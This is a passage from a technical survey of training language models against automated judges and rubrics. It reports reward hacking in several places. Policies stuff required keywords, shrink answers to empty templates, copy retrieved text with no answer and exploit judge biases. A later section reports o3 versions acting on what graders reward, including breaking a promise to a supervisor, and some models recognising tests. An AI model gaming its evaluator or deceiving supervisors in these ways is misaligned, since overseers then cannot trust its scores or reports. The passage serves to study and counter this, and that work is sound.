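Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models to follow constraints. Their main example was Tülu-3-8B-DPO, an open model already trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They wrote 29 more types of constraint, separate from those in IFBench, and combined them with IFEval's 25. Each training prompt carried one or more constraints. They trained the policy with GRPO, and the reward depended only on how many constraints the response met, according to the checking programs.

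| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general answers) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The policy had never trained on IFBench's constraints, so its 19-point gain means it learned something more general than a list of 25 rules. Its accuracy on IFBench's constraints about words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. However, the 29 new training types were designed to teach copying, counting and formatting, which IFBench also tests. The skill transferred to constraints similar to those in training, but it's less clear that it would transfer to a constraint on, say, tone.

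The fall on AlpacaEval 2 is harder to explain as a conflict between task and constraint, because most of its prompts are ordinary requests with no constraint of this kind. The policy's maths, knowledge and reasoning had hardly changed, so its writing probably got worse. But if its answers had become shorter, AlpacaEval's judge may have scored them lower for that alone.

In another test, GPT-4.1 rated responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts without seeing the constraints, and it rated the original model's responses higher than the trained model's. In the medical experiments described earlier, judges without a rubric also preferred an untrained model. But a response that obeys an odd constraint will look odd to a judge that hasn't seen the constraint, so some of this drop in ratings may be unavoidable.

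Some of the decline in quality was avoidable. One prompt posed an algebra problem about the price of potted flowers and asked for at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview" and a few other keywords. The trained policy's reply repeated the keywords in bold over and over. A long solution that mentioned an interview five times would have been awkward but possible.

Goldstein and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the constraints Pyatkin and colleagues had released. The model's IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 43.0. By step 180 the reward had reached its maximum, and the median response to held-out prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 it was 18 words. Some responses contained only the words a constraint demanded, and later ones included empty section headings. Scores fell slightly on two benchmarks that also check a response's content,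 from 39.2 to 37.4 on AdvancedIF and from 32.4 to 31.6 on ComplexBench.

IFBench uses constraints that the policy hasn't seen, but like the training reward, it doesn't check whether the response did what the user asked. It can therefore detect a policy that has memorised 25 rules, but not one that has stopped answering. This makes the gain on IFBench and the loss on AlpacaEval 2 both credible. The Tülu model became better at obeying constraints and worse at answering, and a developer who looked only at IFEval and IFBench would have seen two large improvements and missed the decline.

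When Goldstein and colleagues added content requirements to the reward, the responses didn't collapse, and the same model gained 0.9 points on AdvancedIF and 0.3 on ComplexBench. A version with short, IFEval-style prompts also trained normally, which suggests that the content requirements made the difference, though the prompts' topics differed as well. The drawback was that IFBench scores rose by only 0.8 points. Content requirements also need an LLM judge, so adding them increases the risk of grading error.

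Pyatkin and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added a general reward model to the checking programs. A response that met at least some of its constraints earned a bonus if the reward model also scored it above a threshold, and lost half a point if not. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score rose only to 30, a gain less than a quarter as large as the earlier one. This run used fewer samples per prompt than their standard setup, so the reward model may not account for the whole difference.

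### DPO and GRPO with the same checking programs

The programs that supply rewards for GRPO can also sort responses into preference pairs for DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues compared the two methods on the same prompts, each with up to five constraints. To build the pairs, they sampled responses from five other models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. The chosen response satisfied every constraint in its prompt, and the rejected response failed at least one. This produced pairs for 31,751 prompts. They applied each method to a Tülu model after supervised fine-tuning and to the same model after a further stage of DPO.

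| Starting model | Test | At the start | After DPO on the pairs | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.89 | 85.77 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.67 | 89.65 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO did better in all four comparisons, but its lead was much larger on IFEval (9 and 10 points) than on IFBench (3.4 and 1.3). With 300 test prompts, a difference of 1.3 points could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that GRPO teaches familiar constraints better, but only weak evidence that it generalises better.

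The two methods also learned from different writers. In GRPO the policy wrote its own responses, while the DPO pairs came entirely from other models. DPO on the policy's own samples might have done better. The $\beta$ of 5, far above the usual values, may also have held DPO back. (Versions of DPO that average the log-ratio over the tokens of a response do need larger values.)

Pairs of this kind over-represent easy prompts. Depending on the model, only 6% to 26% of responses satisfied every constraint. Of the fully correct cases, 54% had a single constraint and 2% had five. GRPO can learn from prompts that no model fully solves, because a response earns credit for each constraint it meets. But this comparison trained both methods only on prompts for which pairs existed, so GRPO made little use of that advantage. This may be one reason why GRPO reached only 30.6 on IFBench here, compared with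 44.6 in the main experiment.

Choosing DPO over GRPO doesn't make the criteria more complete. A response that answers the question well and meets four constraints out of five can rank below a weak one that meets all five. Pyatkin and colleagues give no AlpacaEval scores for the models trained on these pairs, so it's unknown whether DPO reduces general quality as much as GRPO did.

How a developer builds the preference pairs can matter as much as the algorithm. In their work on cross-relational preferences, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on 12,000 ordinary pairs, each with one response that passed the checks and one that failed. Its IFEval score rose from 71.2 to 75.7, but its IFBench score fell from 26.5 to 24.8. Its score on FollowBench, which includes constraints on style and situation that no program can check, fell from 50.9 to 46.2. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,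 the IFBench score rose slightly, but the FollowBench score fell as well.

Their own method has a language model alter one constraint in each prompt, for example by changing "under 120 words" to "over 120 words". It then pairs a response that satisfies only the original constraint with one that satisfies only the altered constraint. For each prompt, the response that meets its constraint is marked as chosen and the other as rejected. With the same number of pairs built from IFEval prompts, the Qwen model scored 90.7 on IFEval, 32.0 on IFBench and 55.4 on FollowBench. The IFEval score overstates the improvement because the training prompts came from the same benchmark as the 108 test prompts, but the other two scores also improved.

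A plausible reason is that the same kind of response is chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. If long or formal responses win under one prompt and lose under the other, training does not favor length or formality in general, and the policy has to learn to follow the constraint. A developer could do the same with characters by pairing the illiterate cook's replies with those of a ship's surgeon who reads Latin, and swapping which reply is chosen when the persona changes.

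### Copied passages and missing answers

Criteria that require judgement can also be incomplete. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. Developers often evaluate such systems with a faithfulness judge, which checks whether the documents support what the answer states and doesn't need a correct answer for comparison. If a policy copies a paragraph from a document, the judge is right to pass it because the document fully supports it, even if the paragraph doesn't answer the question.

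Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained RAG policies with GRPO and a related algorithm, using easily computed measures of word overlap in place of the criteria that these judges apply. The policies learned to copy. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions answered with yes, no or maybe, policies from the standard training setup averaged an accuracy of 0.21, compared with 0.51 for the base model. The scoring counted only answers that a policy stated itself, not conclusions contained in copied sentences. Guessing among the three options would score about 0.33, so many of the copied outputs must have contained no answer. Across twelve retrained policies, the correlation between copying and accuracy was −0.74.

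Copying appeared in three model families and on a general-knowledge benchmark. It also occurred every time on papers published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have been reciting those papers from memory.

Nagori then tested a common remedy, a penalty on badly formatted output, in a two-by-two factorial experiment that ran the penalty and a cleaning step separately, together, and not at all. Nagori used the same six random seeds for each combination so that luck in a particular run couldn't be mistaken for an effect of the penalty. The copy rate was 0.27 with cleaning alone and 0.99 with the penalty.

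The penalty stopped growing once the output was bad enough, which may explain the result. GRPO compares responses within a group, so a penalty that has reached its maximum for every response cancels out, and the ranking then depends on word overlap. Text copied from a published paper is also likely to be tidy, so a format penalty doesn't discourage copying.

Policies also learned to game the measure by repeating the user's question inside a tagged block, but their answers stayed as accurate as before. Accuracy depended on whether the extra text replaced the answer. When a policy answered first and copied the question afterwards, the answer was still there and the reader only had to put up with the clutter. The same distinction applies to the cook's remarks about his illiteracy, which may follow advice about the beef or replace it.

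Heavy copying also distorted the measurements. RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit, returned no faithfulness score for 28% to 41% of answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the base model's answers to the same questions. An average over the remaining answers would look normal, so a developer would have to count the missing scores to notice the problem.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) tests policies trained on a faithfulness reward with added penalties for copying or for moving away from the starting model. A KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the starting model, kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. A penalty on copying led the policy to decline most questions. These responses can be perfectly faithful, since a refusal makes no claim that a document could fail to support.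 Every policy raised its reward, but two LLM judges that compared whole answers preferred none of the policies to the original model.

In a legal experiment, the trained model also rarely committed to an answer, although its reward was unrelated to faithfulness. Sahoo and Shenk, in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to produce citations, legal jargon and long responses, then asked it 320 yes-or-no legal questions. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. If missing answers counted as wrong, these figures imply that accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 56% to 66%. But the trained model gave only about 35 usable answers, so the rise could be due to chance, or the model may have kept answering only the easier questions.

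## Measuring results with the evaluator used in training

A developer who measures a trained policy with a new evaluator avoids only those errors of the training evaluator that the new one does not share.

### Real improvement and shared error

In the earlier example of picking the best of 16 responses, quality and error each had a variance of 1. Selection raised the score by 2.5, of which 1.25 was quality. Now let a second evaluator score the selected responses. Its score is $M = Q + E'$, where the error $E'$ also has a variance of 1, is independent of quality, and has a correlation of $r$ with the first evaluator's error. If the first evaluator gave a response the score $s$, the second will on average give it

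$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid S = s] = \frac{1 + r}{2}\, s$$

The numerator is the covariance of the two scores. The quality that both measure contributes 1, and the error they share contributes $r$. The denominator is the variance of the first score. Since the selected responses have an average $s$ of 2.5, the gain measured with the second evaluator is $1.25 \times (1 + r)$.

If the second evaluator's errors are unrelated to the training evaluator's ($r = 0$), it measures a gain of 1.25, which is the real improvement. The measured gain rises to 2.0 at $r = 0.6$ and to 2.5 at $r = 1$, which is the case when a developer reuses the training evaluator. So $r$ is the fraction of the undeserved gain that the second evaluator repeats.

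Measured correlations between judges' errors are well above zero. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A label counted as an error if it differed from the majority label of 100 human annotators. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. Correlations in that range would give reported gains between 1.45 and 2.0 in the best-of-16 example. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected count of less than one if their errors had been independent.

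Adding judges to the panel doesn't remove the shared error. If every member's error has a correlation of $r$ with the training evaluator's, their average score still shows a gain of $1.25 \times (1 + r)$, however many members there are. The members also repeat each other. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

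which comes to about 2.2 for Kohli's nine. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, used 21 judge configurations and got about 2.6.

These correlations are only a rough guide to $r$ after training, because they describe errors on fixed test items, while training pushes a policy toward the errors of one particular judge. An outside judge will catch most of those errors if they are specific to the training judge, as the three-model panel did with the weak medical judge, but it will repeat them if many models share them.

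### Kinds of overlap

Training and evaluation overlap most when both use the same judge with the same prompt, because the judge repeats all its errors except where random sampling changes a verdict. *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges in the same model family and 0.34 between families, and concluded that changing the prompt adds little compared with changing the model family.

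Two different models from the same family still have much in common. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own family, using Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models. A large model from each family served as a judge and smaller ones as contestants, so no judge graded its own writing. Simply checking whether a judge supports its own family more than the others makes a strong family's judge look biased just for recognising good answers. By this test, Qwen seemed heavily biased and Yi hardly at all.

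Awuni and colleagues instead held the contestant fixed and compared judges. The Qwen contestant got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. In all four families, the contestant got more support from its own family's judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and the gap didn't shrink when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to that judge, token for token, and this predictability statistically accounted for much of the effect.

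Models from different companies can be related through a shared teacher. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Mistral model to judge by imitating GPT-4's verdicts and explanations. On pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse response, it chose correctly in only 18% of cases, compared with 27% for the same model taught by GPT-3.5. The model taught by GPT-4 was the more accurate judge on ordinary benchmarks, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the more biased one. In the APC experiments, the separate classifiers that chose and scored replies also shared a teacher.

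Finally, two evaluators may share only the list of constraints. In the earlier split of quality into constraints met, $C$, and everything else, $U$, a judge that applies the list perfectly has an error of $-U$, and so does a second perfect judge from an unrelated company. A shared list is the weakest of these overlaps for grading mistakes, but every judge using it misses whatever it omits, so a panel of any size would still pass the cook's recital.

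### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured what happens when a judge is related to the model that produced the training data. They distinguish three relationships: the judge and that model are the same, one inherits from the other (through fine-tuning or by training on its outputs), or both belong to the same model family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a small student model on each teacher's answers, then had the students compete in pairs with the teachers as judges. Let $W_{ij}$ be student $i$'s win rate when teacher $j$ judges. The leakage score for a pair of students is

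$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - \bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

where $\bar W_i$ is the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$, and likewise for $\bar W_j$. If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate, the averages are 50% and the score is 20%. A score of zero means that changing the judge makes no difference.

| Student | Teachers | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
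|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% |

Every large leakage score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may be unbiased, or they may judge so similarly that each overrates the other's student as much as its own. The leakage score can't distinguish these cases because it compares two judges with each other rather than with human judges.

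Further tests used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini and varied how the judge was related to the training data. The average score across the two benchmarks was 23.6% when the judge had written the data. It was 19% to 22% when a student of the judge had written the data for a new student, so the bias was nearly as large after an extra generation. The score was 8.9% when the judge came from the same series as the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% when it came from an older series. A judge can therefore favor a student trained on data derived from its own outputs more than one trained on data from another model of the same brand.

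The comparison of training methods is the most relevant result for preference pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers gave the 23.6%, but DPO gave only 5.2%. For DPO, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the students on human-written answers, then had each teacher choose between two responses to each prompt. The students therefore learned from the teacher's choices, which carry much less of its style than full answers do.

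This is reassuring about style, but a DPO result could still be inflated by more than 5.2%. Anything that both teachers overrate, such as length, helps both students equally and cancels out of the score. Li and colleagues also chose between only two responses per prompt, while many developers take the best of a larger set and repeat the process for several rounds.

Leakage seems to come mainly from style and format. Judges did no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, but a small classifier could tell which of the three students wrote an answer 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting had nearly the same effect.

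In an earlier study, *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found that style strongly affects judges' scores. They had judges rate answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, as well as overall. Across the models tested, the style rating had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall rating, and conciseness only 0.11. When they altered the best model's answers, changing an important fact in each lowered the score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The comparison isn't quite even, since one false statement leaves most of an answer intact and sarcasm affects every line.

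The judges in that study are obsolete, but its lesson about measurement still applies. Scores on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, had a correlation of 0.81 with people's votes on Chatbot Arena but only 0.40 with HELM, a set of tests with known answers. Two preference measures may agree because both respond to style, so checking whether the answers are right requires a different kind of measure.

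### The dispute over self-preference

Another worry is that the judge may favour its own writing when the policy was trained from the same model as the judge. Many researchers have reported this self-preference, but a good model should often prefer its own answers because they are often better.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified from unjustified self-preference by using problems with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but were more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong.

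In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) offered another explanation for that 86%. Problems that the judge got wrong are hard for it, so it may be unable to recognise the right answer no matter who wrote the wrong one. They tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. Any preference for the substitute can't be a preference for the judge's own writing.

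They applied this control to four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. Only 51% of the earlier examples stayed statistically significant, and about a tenth of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. In their reproduction of the maths test, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 33%, but it was slightly more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers over other models' by 20 percentage points, though on only 20 problems. Chen and colleagues had found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced undeserved self-preference, but this benefit was inconsistent with the control in place.

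So self-preference exists, but there is much less of it than earlier figures implied. A wrong answer that passes inflates the measured result of a trained policy whatever the cause, but the cause determines the remedy. If the judge passes a wrong answer because the answer resembles its own writing, an unrelated judge of the same ability should catch the mistake. If the judge can't solve the problem, equally capable judges from other companies will probably pass the answer too, and the developer needs a stronger judge, an expert or a known answer. The family effect that Awuni and colleagues measured may also partly reflect this inability, because related models probably find the same questions hard.

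Splitting the judgement into explicit criteria doesn't remove self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judge models check whether outputs met the constraints in IFEval, which a program can verify. Eleven of the twelve judges wrongly passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models, although the difference was statistically significant for only two. For one of them, a large Qwen model, wrong passes were 30% more common on its own outputs.

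On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about communication were more vulnerable than criteria about accuracy, so the bias may be a particular problem when evaluating personas, which depend heavily on manner. A majority vote of five judges reduced the bias on IFEval but didn't eliminate it.

### Dietz's circularity argument

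The computer scientist Laura Dietz draws a more general conclusion in the University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* (2026). Her field is search, where developers increasingly build an LLM judge into the system, for example to put the most relevant documents first. She accepts that this works and that people confirm the improvement, but she argues that it makes the judge a worse measure. Researchers validate the judge on systems that don't use it, developers then adopt it because it helps, and soon all the systems on the leaderboard contain the signal that ranks them. The leaderboard then rewards agreement with the judge, and readers can't detect this from the scores.

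Dietz and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2025 with 60 systems from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. An LLM judge called UMBRELA and human assessors each graded how relevant the documents were. The researchers ranked the systems by each set of grades and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of systems and 0 when they agree on half.

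Kendall's tau between UMBRELA's ranking of the systems and the human assessors' ranking was originally 0.84, so they disagreed about the order of roughly 8% of pairs of systems. Dietz and colleagues then reordered every system's results by UMBRELA's grades, which improved the results according to the human assessors. But when UMBRELA also scored the reordered results, tau fell to 0.63, and to 0.44 among the top 20 systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human assessors.

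This is nearly the $r = 1$ case from the start of this section, because the same grades were used to order the documents and to score that order. It shows both real improvement and inflation. The fall in tau probably overstates the damage a little, since reordering also made the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder for any evaluator to rank.

Dietz's boldest claim is that developers can train a system against any safeguard added to an automated evaluator, whether they use several judges, hide the labels, vary the prompts or choose judges from different families. Dietz argues that a system can contain anything such an evaluator contains, and that only human judgement can't be built into the system.

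A developer can use a whole panel of evaluators as the reward. Hidden criteria offer less protection than they seem to, because a language model can often predict them. Dietz and colleagues call these "predictable secrets". Some policies can defeat a safeguard without access to it. In one case, policies trained against one judge also deceived a benchmark's judge that was not used in their training.

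Dietz is writing about a whole research field, where developers sooner or later build any published judge into their systems. But a developer with one policy can keep a judge out of training, even if it could be used there. The gain measured with that judge is then inflated only by errors it shares with the training judge.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) improved a research agent's prompt using a judge from one model family, then rescored 12 held-out tasks with a judge from another. The gain was 0.129 with the outside judge and 0.069 with the original. Twelve tasks are too few to show that the gain was larger with the outside judge, but it clearly wasn't specific to the original one.

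Developers can overfit to human judgements too. They can train a reward model on recorded judgements, and OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was trained partly on users' clicks. Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry did well with human voters. Human ratings, like those of an LLM judge, are protected from overfitting only while nobody has optimised for them. People have the further advantage that their errors are less like a language model's. Dietz takes account of this by recommending fresh human judgements of the current systems in every cycle.

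Using an evaluator to choose between versions also makes its score for the chosen version less reliable. Suppose a developer saves 16 equally good versions of the cook, and the reference evaluator's average score for each has a random error of 1 point. The top-scoring version will seem about 1.8 points better than average. If the developer picks it and reports that same score, the result will be too high by about that much, even though no version trained on the reference evaluator. The developer can avoid this by scoring the chosen version on a final set of prompts and ratings that played no part in the choice.

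### What independent measurement takes

The least expensive part is a panel of unrelated judges, which should come from different model families than the training judge, the policy and the model that wrote the training data. Dietz and colleagues suggest leaving out the vote of any judge that shares a lineage with the system it grades. Keeping the judges unrelated is easy to get wrong. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trains policies with either a small Qwen judge or gpt-oss-20b, and sensibly reserves a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, for the final scores. But gpt-oss-120b is related to gpt-oss-20b, which may bias the comparison between the two training judges.

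Nine judges can give about as much information as two independent ones, so three well-chosen judges may be enough. Reporting their scores separately shows more than reporting an average. The developer can also test the judges with planted cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends including cases that should fail, so that a pass is a warning. For the cook, one could be a conversation in which he replies chattily although his persona sheet says he is mute. If a judge passes that reply, the fault is in the judge.

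Human raters have to judge the final model's responses, because an automated evaluator's error rates change with the policy. They can compare responses from the policies before and after training, in random order and without knowing which is which. If they have no real preference, the share of comparisons won by the trained policy will fall within about 10 percentage points of 50% in 95% of samples of 100 comparisons, and within about 5 points in 95% of samples of 400. A few dozen ratings are therefore enough to detect a severe decline in quality, but not a modest improvement.

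Raters work faster when they are shown the judge's label and asked to correct it, but they tend to agree with whatever they see. Dietz and colleagues propose including deliberately wrong labels to check whether raters notice.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), Dietz describes a different division of labour. Experts read anonymous responses in random order and note what a good response must contain or avoid. A language model may tidy the wording of each note and then look for matches in all the responses, but may not add criteria of its own. The tool is a prototype, and whether it improves accuracy is untested. It addresses the weakness of a shared list because the experts write new criteria after seeing what the policies produce. For example, an expert who had read ten responses that didn't answer the question would soon add "answers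 the question" as a criterion.

Testing the policy on constraints it hasn't trained on shows whether it learned to follow personas in general or only those in the training prompts. For characters, this means new people with new facts, preferably written after training by someone who hasn't seen the training list. The developer can also ask a language model to guess the new constraints from the prompt alone, and if it guesses most of them, they are too predictable.

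The report should then give the training evaluator's score next to the independent ones, each before and after training. An invented report on the cook might look like this:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge, replies passed | 60% | 90% |
| Unrelated panel, same constraints | 55% | 72% |
| Unrelated panel, new personas | 54% | 58% |
| Readers choosing the trained cook (400 comparisons) | | 53% |

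The policy improved by 30 points according to the training judge alone, but by 17 according to the panel. The 13-point difference isn't an exact measure of inflation, because the two evaluators' ordinary error rates also differ. Little of the improvement carries over to new personas, and the readers' preference could be due to chance. These results suggest that the policy got better at this one list of constraints, with no clear benefit to readers.

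Rao and Callison-Burch published scores from two judges for a policy that was trained and evaluated with the same Gemini model. They sampled new responses to 81 prompts from both the untrained and the trained policy, and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them. The trained policy averaged 0.795 with either judge. But GPT-5.4-mini gave the untrained policy 0.772, a higher score than Gemini had, so the gain was only 0.023 with GPT-5.4-mini. They warn that the smaller gain may not be entirely due to the change of judge, because the responses were also new.

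### When the policy acts on what it thinks the grader wants

Independent evaluators remove shared errors from a result, but they can't correct for a policy that behaves differently because it expects a grade. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, meaning that the model has some representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking goes further than the cook's recital, which training can reinforce even if the policy has no notion of a judge.

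Reward-seeking is hard to observe, because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to help the user act alike whenever the grader rewards help. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style and that users prefer its opposite. For the other copy, they implied the reverse. If $f$ is the coding style, the measure is

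$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{users want } f)$$

where each rate is how often that copy writes in style $f$. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Using two copies cancels any tendency to adopt a style just because the documents mention it.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. To check the method, they measured a gpt-oss-120b model that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

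*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without the tool. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that graders reward finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they said that graders reward honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

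Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, probably because they discuss honesty so much. The difference between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The size of the trend also varied between tests, and these versions of o3 did not get the safety training that a released model gets.

The 9% result is troubling for measurement because someone who tested only that copy would have found a fairly honest model. Replacing the judge with an unrelated panel or with people wouldn't have changed the finding, because the model did behave honestly in the test. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend testing for reward-seeking during training as well as after it. This approach also has limits, because some models recognised the tests. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a trap and sided with the user.

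There is no evidence yet that small policies trained on persona pairs form beliefs about graders. A developer who starts from a large reasoning model has more reason to worry. They could compare the cook's replies to obvious test questions with his replies in ordinary conversations.

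## Changes to training that reduce exploitation of the evaluator

An independent measurement can show that a policy has exploited its evaluator, but only after the developer has paid for the training run. A stronger training judge makes exploitation less likely, as the medical experiments showed. Developers can also fix the criteria before training, vary which criteria count, combine several judges, limit how much the policy changes, or penalise faults they have already seen. These changes address different errors, so one that works against vague criteria may do nothing about faults the judge cannot detect.

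### Repairing the rubric before training

The cook's recital got full marks because none of his constraints required an answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, search for gaps like this before any policy trains on the rubric. Their system, RubricArmor, starts from a rubric that a language model wrote for one prompt and repeats four steps:

1. An attacking model writes a complete answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
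2. An LLM judge grades the answer against the rubric. If it passes everything, a quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious.
3. A repairing model rewrites the rubric to catch the defect. It has a record of earlier attacks, so that it doesn't undo old repairs.
4. The new rubric replaces the old one if the flawed answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model agrees that the valid criteria are intact.

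The process ends after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted repair. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checked only for Paris, so an answer that put Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checked the location. An attacker could also write the cook's recital, and the repair would add the criterion "answers the question".

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which one response was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics ranked 77.1% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt. On one benchmark the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described defects without writing an answer,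 and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects.

Accuracy on fixed pairs may not predict how well a reward works in training, as the survey of reward models by Liu and colleagues warns. Yang, Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 prompts from real users. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

| Policy | Before training | Single-attempt rubrics | Best earlier method | RubricArmor |
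|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

The advantage over the best earlier method is small, and some of it could come from errors shared by GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the rewards, and GPT-4.1, which judged the results. The experiments also didn't compare the training judge with a reference evaluator during training, so they don't show how much exploitation the repairs prevented. The evidence that the rubrics improved is stronger, because they also ranked the fixed pairs more accurately than single-attempt rubrics when Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek models applied them.

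RubricArmor needs many model calls per rubric, but only once, before training. For a persona whose constraints apply to every prompt, one repaired rubric might be enough for the whole training run. The main weakness is that the same model attacks, confirms, repairs and reviews. If it misses a fault, the fault stays in the rubric, and if it reports a fault that isn't there, the repair may penalise good answers.

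### Dropping random criteria

Even a repaired rubric is a fixed target, and a policy that finds a shortcut earns the same reward for it at every step. The risk is greatest with generic criteria such as "well-organized", because one template can satisfy them on thousands of prompts. *Rubric Dropout*, by Yang, Guo and colleagues, addresses this by leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward. At each training step:

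1. The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt, and the judge grades them on every criterion.
2. The program randomly drops a fraction $f$ of the criteria but always keeps at least three. All responses in the group share the same selection, because otherwise some would win by drawing easier criteria.
3. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that the response meets:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

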